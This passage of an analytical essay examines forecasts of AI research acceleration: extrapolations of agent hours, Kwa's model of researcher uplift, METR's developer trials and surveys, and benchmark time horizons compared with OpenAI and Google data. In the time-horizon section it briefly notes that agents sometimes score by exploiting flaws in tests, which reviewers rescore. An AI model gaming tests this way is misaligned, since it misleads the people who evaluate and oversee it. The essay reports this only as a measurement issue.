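That check matters because the GB300 and its close relative, the B300, made up about 47% of the estimated capacity in mid-2026. If the formula overstated only those two chips, and by half, growth would be about 3.5-fold, well outside the published interval. If it overstated every chip equally, the growth rate would not change. In either case, the interval doesn't account for possible error in the formula. The digital-worker estimate has a very wide interval, partly because Epoch AI used several methods that disagreed, so it better reflects the uncertainty.

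### What a sound extrapolation needs

Extending a curve first requires an explanation of why the quantity grows. Agent hours per researcher are the product of the share of researchers who use agents, the number of agents each user runs, and how long each agent runs per day. The share can't exceed 100%, and an agent can't run for more than 24 hours a day (three agent-workdays), so eventually only the number of agents per user can keep growing.

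The number of agents each researcher can keep busy may set a ceiling, which the forecaster should state and defend. If every researcher could keep four agents busy nonstop, the ratio would level off at about 17 agent-workdays per human workday, assuming a five-day human week. With sixteen agents each, it would level off at about 67, which is plausible because more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers already reached sixteen at peak times in October. But agents can start and direct subagents, so human attention may not be the limit. The ceiling would then depend on chips and money, and it could be far higher. A forecaster who expects 760 is in effect assuming that agents will manage most of the other agents, and should say so.

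If the growth comes from a series of new models, as Willison suspects, a smooth curve is the wrong shape. Use would jump when staff get a better model and stay roughly level until the next one. Extrapolating from the weeks after a release would then overestimate growth, and extrapolating from a quiet period would underestimate it. A forecast should give the results of all these curves and reasons for preferring one, not just the curve that fits best.

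Epoch AI's work on memory shipments is a small example of better practice. Nvidia's H200 chip has 76% more memory than the H100, but the available sales data combined the two. Epoch AI separated them by modeling the shift from one chip to the other as a logistic (S-shaped) curve anchored to six public data points. To account for uncertainty, it ran the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. The S-shape makes sense here because one product was replacing another, so its share could only move between 0% and 100%.

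A forecaster should also check the forecast against data left out of the fit. OpenAI's November report makes this possible for agent hours, since the fit used only figures from June and August. For mid-October, the exponential curve predicts a ratio of 7.8, and the curves with ceilings of 100, 20 and 4 predict 7.6, 6.7 and 3.8 respectively. The actual ratio was about 8. Calculating that ratio requires converting calendar days to workdays. The growth rate doesn't require this conversion, and it also matches the exponential curve: an 11-fold rise in the five months from May to October is a doubling about every 44 days, close to the 46 days of the original fit.

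The naive forecast therefore passed a test two months ahead. The test rules out a ceiling of 4 and counts somewhat against a ceiling of 20, though OpenAI changed some of its methods between the two reports and the gap between 6.7 and 8 is not large. It can't distinguish the exponential from a curve with a ceiling of 100. The cost curves did worse over the same two months. The fit starting in late March overestimated October's use by nearly 30%, and the fit starting in July overestimated it more than threefold.

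Naam gives another example of a forecast that did not match later data. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Even a curve that correctly predicts how many hours agents work can fail to predict what they accomplish in those hours.

The curves for agent hours will separate in 2027. In late March, the exponential predicts a ratio of about 91, the curve with a ceiling of 100 predicts 50, and the curve with a ceiling of 20 predicts 18. One figure from OpenAI for that month, counted the same way as in August, would be enough to tell them apart.

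## Does more agent work mean more research?

OpenAI divides AI research into inputs, the process that researchers put them through, and outputs. Coding agents are an input, along with data, human labor and compute. The output is a more capable model. Agent-workdays, tokens and lines of code measure the inputs or the amount of activity in the process. Nobody has a good count of the findings that improve the next model, such as a training method that works, a cheaper way to run a model, or a result that leads researchers to drop an unpromising line of work.

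Agents can do a lot of work without producing acceptable research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers wrote down the main questions from two of their unpublished AI papers. Frontier agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of compute and API credits to answer them. An agent that ran throughout would have logged 18 agent-workdays. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the researchers, but soon dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data, and both agents stopped with less than half their API budget spent. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The test covers only two cases, and the researchers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

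OpenAI says its figures on the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the relationship between code and research progress is uncertain. Estimating that relationship requires some knowledge of how researchers spend their time.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output. An uplift of 2, in his usage, means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything, including thinking and meetings, twice as fast.

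His simplest model splits a researcher's work into code (C) and everything else (N), such as planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Economists often combine two inputs like these with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the researcher's output, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Suppose agents multiply the code by M and change nothing else. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels N, which leaves the uplift U:

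U = M^β

If researchers once spent half their time coding (β = 0.5), eight times as much code multiplies research output by U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. The gain is less than eightfold because the other half of the job has not sped up. At this β, each further doubling of code raises research output by 41%.

The assumption that coding took half the time is a guess. Kwa used roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Eight times the code more than doubles research output only if coding took more than a third of the time.

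Cobb-Douglas also makes an assumption about how well code can replace the rest of the work. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. Code and judgment would be substitutes if a researcher could run every version of an experiment instead of deciding which one to run. They would be complements if each extra experiment needed a person to interpret it.

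The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts a number on this. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative cost changes by 1%. At σ = 0, people use the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost. Values between 0 and 1 describe complements, and values above 1 describe substitutes. Kwa used a formula that allows any constant σ:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

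At σ = 1 this becomes Cobb-Douglas. Kwa then assumed that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, both before and after AI. If agents make each hour of coding g times as productive, two equations follow:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M, which is 8, but not g. So for each value of σ, Kwa found the g that would produce eight times the code and then calculated the uplift:

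| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely moves because σ affects it in two ways that nearly cancel. When code and other work are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend more of their time on other work. At σ = 0.5, coding falls from half their time to 17%. They produce eight times the code in a third of the hours, so agents must have made coding 23 times faster, and the freed time lets researchers do two-thirds more of everything else. When the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so they need a much smaller speedup per hour to produce eight times the code, and they do less of the other work.

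The cancellation is also partly luck. For σ near 1, the uplift's sensitivity to σ is proportional to (ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure is close to that. For a thirtyfold rise in code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5, 5.5 at σ = 1 and 8.5 at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5 the uplift could never pass 4, however much code the agents wrote, unless they also sped up the rest of the job. So the model gives a fairly stable estimate for mid-2026, but extrapolating the code curve would require a good value for σ.

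Kwa thinks the data rule out the lowest values of σ. At σ = 0, researchers would have no use for more than twice the code, so an eightfold rise could not have happened. Values below 0.5 would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take up less than 17% of people's time, which he finds implausible. His argument assumes that researchers allocate their time well. Someone who is confident that code and judgment are strong complements could use the same figures to conclude that Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful.

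### Cheap code and wordy code

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. Kwa's first correction drops that assumption, because agents probably speed up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, much more than code that could ruin a large training run. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, a 22.6-fold speedup on the low-stakes half implies a 2.8-fold speedup on the high-stakes half, and the uplift falls to 2.49. If low-stakes code made up 30% to 90% of coding time, the uplift ranges from 2.66 to 2.33.

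The second correction is for the wordiness of code written with AI. In METR's early 2025 randomized trial, developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa took a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. With both corrections, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in the first of those quarters, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. If that is right, most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 is a real increase in code rather than wordier code.

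Other problems are harder to quantify. Researchers may have agents write code that does little for the research, or write code because it has become fun. The eightfold figure is also a mean across contributors, and the square-root rule overstates the benefit when a few people account for most of the growth. If half the staff wrote as much as before and the other half wrote 15 times as much, the mean would still be 8, but the average uplift would be about 2.4 instead of 2.8.

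The basic estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumed that agents speed up only coding. A 1.3-fold speedup in the rest of the job would raise it from 2.83 to 3.22. He concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

Nate Rush, also at METR, commented on a draft that a doubling was plausible but that he thought Kwa had drawn too much from one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush pointed out, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also less sure than Kwa about which people the company's average covers. Rush and Kwa agree on the method but differ on how much to discount the code, which determines whether the uplift is above or below 2.

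Anthropic has data that could narrow the range. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw code and pull-request counts for some of the company's research teams when it examined Anthropic's progress in the autumn. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes redactions that prevent outsiders from narrowing the range themselves.

### Work that nobody would have paid for

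Low-value code affects almost every way of measuring what agents contribute. When agents make a kind of task take little effort, people start doing versions of it that they would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks".

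Suppose a dashboard would take a researcher ten hours to build by hand but takes half an hour with an agent. Measured by speed, the researcher is now 20 times as productive on this task. But nobody built the dashboard when it took ten hours, so if the team was using its time sensibly, it was worth less than ten hours of work. It is presumably worth at least half an hour, since somebody now builds it. The true gain in value is therefore between 1 and 20 times, and the speed figure gives only the upper limit.

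The same reasoning applies to the 800 error fixes Claude shipped at Anthropic. Nobody had taken on the job before, which suggests the company valued the fixes at less than the four years of an engineer's time they would have required.

Counting only the tasks that people did before has the opposite fault, because it leaves out new work, some of which is very valuable, such as an experiment that used to be too laborious to try. OpenAI likewise tells its customers that a business can fix a process that "once demanded too much specialist time". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that measures such as the share of work that AI does also miss changes in what a company chooses to work on.

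Better measures of the amount of work still don't show whether the work was useful. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of unaided work. This method should largely correct for wordy code, because padding adds little to the time needed to reproduce what the code does. But it still counts the full time needed to reproduce a pointless feature.

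In a similar study, a METR (2026) researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

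### What randomized trials measured

A controlled experiment avoids much of this guesswork because it compares the same kind of task with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, they broke large projects into pieces of an hour or two and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developers could use any AI tools they liked or none. The developers recorded their screens and reported their times.

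The developers made their estimates before they knew which group a task would fall into, so the estimates could not favor either group, and comparing them with actual times gave a fair measure of AI's effect. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

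The developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment still matters, because they had just done the work themselves and thought the tools had sped them up.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to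 shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

METR does not trust these results and thinks the true speedup was larger. To take part, developers had to accept doing about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. So the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

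The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably drove some developers away too. Those who stayed found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. Hours per task is a poor measure when a person works on several tasks at once, as most of OpenAI's researchers now do.

METR is considering several replacements. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that more people comply. It could give every developer the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back, but they would no longer be doing their own real work, which was the first trial's main strength. Or it could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, though even more of them would then refuse to take part.

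METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models cause "material acceleration", while the trial method has become unreliable. Developers turned down paid work rather than give up AI, which is some evidence that it helps. But developers in the first trial only believed that AI was making them faster, and people can refuse to give up a tool because of such a belief.

### What people say about their own productivity

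AI companies mostly estimate productivity gains by asking their staff. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March was the median answer in a Slack poll of 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

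METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). Staff put little effort into them, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Staff may also be answering a different question from the one that matters, because METR suspects they estimate how long their current tasks would take by hand. Those estimates would include work that nobody would have done by hand, such as building some of the dashboards.

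METR had criticized Anthropic's surveys before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the survey did little to support that conclusion because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Survey faults can therefore also weaken a company's claim that AI is doing little.

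METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. For speed, it asked how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. Three other questions asked about value. One asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and another asked how many months it would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The medians on the value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times, so the same people reported much smaller gains in value than in speed.

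Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents' median estimate of their uplift a year earlier, in March 2025, was 1.3 times. That month falls within the period of METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down. The respondents and the trial's developers are different groups, so this is only a warning sign. METR's own staff, who know that trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be keener on AI than most.

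One could use the first trial to correct Anthropic's poll. Developers in the trial felt 1.25 times as fast but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the poll's median of 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7, which is close to Kwa's estimates. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured whether the same bias applies to different people using far better tools.

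METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers as well as the people doing the work. Individuals are poor judges partly because they notice the tasks that have become faster and overlook the ones that now slow them down.

### What researchers would give up for their agents

Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI tools. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because employers capture most of the benefit of faster work, which makes an employee's own pay a poor measure of it, and because some respondents offered more than their whole wage. METR suggested asking what an employer would accept instead.

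OpenAI's November survey comes closer to that, because it asked about the team's resources. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company asked 101 members of its research organization what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

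The headcount answer implies an uplift of roughly 1.7. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, people. Kwa's uplift is a stricter measure because it refers to the same people working faster. Doubling a team's speed usually helps more than doubling its size, because a larger team has to divide up the work and coordinate. A headcount uplift of 1.7 would therefore be somewhat less than 1.7 on Kwa's scale, which is below even his lower range, although he studied a different company.

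Infobae reports a more favorable answer from OpenAI, where 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Taken literally, this means the agents are worth more than one person. The two answers are compatible if the colleagues that researchers would lose are worth more than a mid-career engineer, which is likely in a group that still credits people with most of the ideas behind its models. The researchers also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone builds on it.

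Both questions were hypothetical, and no team at OpenAI lost anyone as a result of its answers. To give people a reason to answer its own survey carefully, METR has proposed taking AI tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. Some may have assumed that they could fall back on slightly older agents, which would make the frontier ones seem less valuable. Others may have pictured three months of disruption, since they have reorganized their work around agents.

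## Do longer benchmark tasks mean longer unaided work in practice?

Trials and surveys measure people who work with agents, but the forecast that AI will build its own successors depends on how much an agent can finish alone. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. By November 2026 the longest horizons had reached about a working week, and some forecasters extend the trend to tasks of months and years. Data from inside OpenAI and Google give much shorter figures, in minutes.

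### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays contractors to do most of the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

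Agents then try each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for runs in which an agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Here the S-shape runs downward, from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

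p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how steeply the curve falls.

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. These figures imply a shallow success curve (s ≈ 0.58), on which each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

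A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Combining short tasks does not make a long one either. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

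### A steady trend with wide error bars

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% horizon as a way to express what AI systems can do in human terms. METR's first results showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, fixed or removed some faulty ones, and estimated the trend again:

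| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over one year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 89 days by 17. Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, which suggests that growth has sped up. But the new tasks also made growth look faster over the same years. They lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line through them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 2019 row stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

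The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. After the revision, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the upper end is so high because METR needs tasks a model can't do to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available.

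In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the edge of the range METR can measure reliably, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours at 50% success, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the result is best read as "at least 16 hours". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm that followed. He pointed out that the test lacked hard enough tasks only at 50% success, and that plenty remained for measuring success at 80% or 95%. He is right about the test, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range. But that was about nine times as long as Opus 4.5's 80% horizon a few months earlier.

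Harder tasks are also expensive to time. Five people attempting a 40-hour task would need 200 hours of paid expert work, and some of them would fail. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January collection, and it used estimates for the others. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) as one reason not to take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

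*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty in the human times affects models' estimated horizons much more than their doubling time. METR uses only successful human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who would have taken longest tend to give up. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

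If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, its estimates of how long those tasks take people would be too short. The newest models' time horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR extended its collection again on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks remove the old ceiling, but most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

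### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the day after METR's report, Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks of different lengths. He found that at 80% success, the agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that a forecaster relying on benchmarks would have expected tasks of roughly nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours at Google (41 times as long).

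METR has not measured every model, so Naam got the benchmark figures indirectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models that METR had tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Starting from a model with a known horizon H₀ and score E₀, the rule for a model with score E is

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀) ÷ 5)

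A model that scores ten points higher should therefore manage tasks four times as long. The rule fits the general pace of progress well. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By this rule, task length doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days. Because the rule comes from METR's results, this agreement is only a check for consistency.

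The gap would remain even if the conversion rule were poor. METR measured Mythos Preview's four hours directly, which is 15 times Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI. The index adds only about another factor of two to the gap, to allow for the better models that OpenAI had by October.

Naam also raised OpenAI's figure before comparing it, by adjusting the success rates for failures that may not reflect an agent's ability. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous requests or unsolvable problems, and sometimes the agents' tools break. Naam reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much.

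A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows how much adjusting for impossible requests could matter. Suppose OpenAI's October success rates, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, apply at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through these two points, has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 10% of the requests were impossible for anyone, the agents' success rates on the remaining tasks would be 51% and 39%, and their 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. Such corrections could shrink a 33-fold gap to 20-fold or 12-fold, but would not close it.

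The unadjusted calculation gives the same 16 minutes that Naam got after adjusting his estimate upward. OpenAI's agents therefore probably fail more often on short tasks than a curve through the longer ones predicts, as would happen if some requests fail regardless of length.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that horizon is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI's agents.

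### Why the two measures differ

Much of the gap may arise because the two measures time different people. METR times contractors who are new to a task, and it says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A researcher who knows the codebase would be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. If that factor applied in full, a 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher would take a METR contractor about 160 minutes, and OpenAI's 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold and Google's to about fourfold. Naam replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, which is true, but on a logarithmic scale a factor of ten accounts for two-thirds of a 33-fold gap.

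It is unclear how much of this correction to apply, because an AI classifier estimated the human times in OpenAI's data. The full correction may apply if the estimates are for an experienced colleague. If they are for a capable person who lacks that colleague's context, the two measures already use the same kind of time, and none of the gap comes from context.

The tasks also differ: METR's are self-contained, while a request at work may depend on last week's meeting or a team's unwritten habits. *Against the METR graph*, by the essayist Nathan Witkin, criticizes the test on these grounds, and acknowledges that METR itself published a list of the differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit resources such as computing power, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace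 knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do a well-specified eight-hour task is unlikely to manage a vague one. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of agents' current limits than of their ability to do office work.

METR's scoring favors agents more than OpenAI's does. METR's programs check whether the result passes a test, and when METR had agents' work scored as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether the agent did what the researcher asked, which is closer to scoring the work as a whole. But the classifier can still accept flawed work. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, OpenAI's true horizon is below 16 minutes.

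METR's tasks stay the same from model to model, apart from occasional revisions, while researchers choose which work to give agents, knowing roughly what they can do. If people at OpenAI respond to a better model by giving it harder work of the same length, the length of the work won't reflect some of the improvement.

A forecast of unaided research should keep some of these differences in the comparison. Vague requests are a poor measure of a model's ability, but they are part of research, and an agent that works alone has to deal with them. Agents that wrote requests for other agents would have to write clear ones. Naam's figure is therefore a better guide than METR's to how much work a company can leave to its agents today, though METR's is better for comparing one model with the next.

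### A constant gap or a growing one?

If the gap stays the same size, it only delays the predicted dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 131 days per doubling, agents inside OpenAI would reach any given task length about 22 months after the benchmark predicts. At METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 18 months. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

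Naam argues that the gap is growing and, according to Faisal, thinks it has roughly tripled since June. If so, and if the internal horizon grew at all, the forecast figure must have more than tripled in the four months to October, doubling at least every 77 days. That is faster than any trend METR has published, but OpenAI's staff moved to a much stronger model during those months. Measuring over a period chosen around one release can exaggerate growth in the benchmark estimate.

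OpenAI's success rates cover a longer period. In March they were 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Drawing the same kind of curve through the March and October rates gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
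| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Over the same seven months, METR's trends imply growth of 3.1-fold (if the doubling time is 131 days) to 3.9-fold (if it is 3.6 months). The gap between the benchmark and agents inside OpenAI therefore stayed about constant at 35% success and widened a little at 50%. At 80% it grew two- to threefold, much as Naam says. The same data can support either side, depending on how reliable an agent is required to be.

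The bottom row is the least reliable because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 80% horizon would be 24 minutes if the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, and about 10 minutes if it had been 37%. Naam's analysis supports the finding of slow growth at 80%, but it uses the same company's data, the same classifier and the same changing mix of tasks.

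Impossible requests could also hold down the 80% horizon even as models improve. If a fifth of all requests fail whatever the agent does, no agent can exceed an 80% success rate on tasks of any length. A company might remove that limit quickly by writing better requests and fixing its tools.

Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes a little over seven doublings. OpenAI's agents would get there in about two and a half years with a doubling every 131 days, but would need more than eleven years with a doubling every 19 months.

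Evidence from other fields favors a constant gap. METR found that horizons for other kinds of work were at very different levels but showed similar exponential growth, so software may be ahead of messier work by a fixed number of doublings. The gap could instead grow because of how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works best where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks contain such tasks for the same reason. If training mainly improves work that a program can check, benchmark scores will rise faster than ability at work that only a person can judge.

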